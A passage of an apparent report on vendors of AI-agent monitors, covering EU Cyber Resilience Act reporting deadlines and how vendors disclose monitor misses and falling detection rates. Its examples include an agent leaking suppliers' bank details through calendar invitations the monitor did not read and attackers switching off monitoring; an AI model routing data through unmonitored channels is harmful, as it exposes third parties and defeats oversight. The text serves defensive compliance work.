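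Customers often change models without telling their security vendor, and a model's supplier may also change it. The product should read the model's version from the agent's records and warn the customer when it has no test results for that version. Until test results are available, the fixed rules can keep blocking actions while the AI reviewer returns to alert-only mode. A vendor can include tests of widely used models in the basic price and give a test kit to customers who use less common ones.

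### Reporting exploited flaws in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

The Act covers software that users install or otherwise receive to run themselves. It does not normally cover software that users access on the vendor's computers, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. The Act therefore covers an endpoint program or a gateway on the customer's server, along with any remote processing by the manufacturer that the installed product needs in order to work. It probably does not cover a monitor that exists only as an online service. A vendor that sells both kinds of product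 will find it simpler to follow one procedure for all of them.

Manufacturers must report both product flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. Under the European Union's text, an incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it puts or could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

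Suppose a customer complains at 10:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 that attackers are using a flaw in the vendor's endpoint program to switch off monitoring, and the vendor confirms this at once. Using the time limits in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Tuesday 8 December, 10:00 |
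| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday 10 December, 10:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | 30 December, if the fix is ready on 16 December |

For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the full notification. The manufacturer files each report once, through a shared EU platform, and the report normally goes to both the national response team and the EU's cyber security agency.

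These duties also apply to products that went on sale before the Act takes full effect (Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)), and they continue after the vendor stops supporting a product. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that manufacturers need not search their old products for past exploits, but that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the deadline running. A vendor's support staff therefore need to recognise such a complaint, even at a weekend, and know whom to call.

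The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team may tell them instead. Reporting an event does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, which weakens one common reason for not reporting.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle security flaws in a product for at least five years, unless they expect customers to use it for less time. They must also test the product regularly, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. The Act lists identity management systems, software that removes malware and systems that collect security logs as "important" products (Hannes Snellman's *Important products with digital elements*). Their makers need an outside assessment if they do not fully apply recognised standards.

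### Telling customers about misses and outdated claims

An ordinary miss probably doesn't trigger the Act. If a monitor misinterprets an agent's task and lets a harmful payment through, nobody has necessarily exploited a flaw in the monitor. Customers will hear about such misses only if the vendor chooses to tell them or the contract requires it.

Every vendor should expect to have misses to report. Suppose a vendor has 400 customers, each with two misbehaving runs a year, and its monitor misses 5% of those runs. That makes 40 misses a year. If the vendor knows of none, its customers are probably not finding the misses or not reporting them.

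When a vendor learns that its monitor missed an incident, it should first find out which other customers are exposed. For example, a customer might discover that an agent leaked suppliers' bank details in calendar invitations, which the monitor did not read. The vendor can search for the same sequence of tool calls in the records of other customers who have agreed to such searches. Even if the search finds nothing, the vendor should then warn every customer whose monitoring has the same gap, because they may want to block invitations to outsiders until it is fixed.

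The notice can omit the name of the customer that was hit and the exact wording of an attack while still giving the affected versions, the action that went undetected, a temporary measure and a date for the next update. Three days is a reasonable limit for a first warning about a gap that other customers can close themselves.

Vendors should also tell existing customers when a published figure goes out of date. A correction on the website reaches new buyers, but not a company that chose its approval rules two years ago based on the old figure. If a new version detects 85% of misbehaving runs instead of 95%, it misses three times as many, and Maria's employer may want a second person to approve payments. The vendor should send both figures to every customer and reseller on the day it releases the version, explain what changed, and let customers keep the old version for as long as it is safe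 to run. If neither version meets the detection rate in the contract, the customer should be able to leave with a refund for the unused months.
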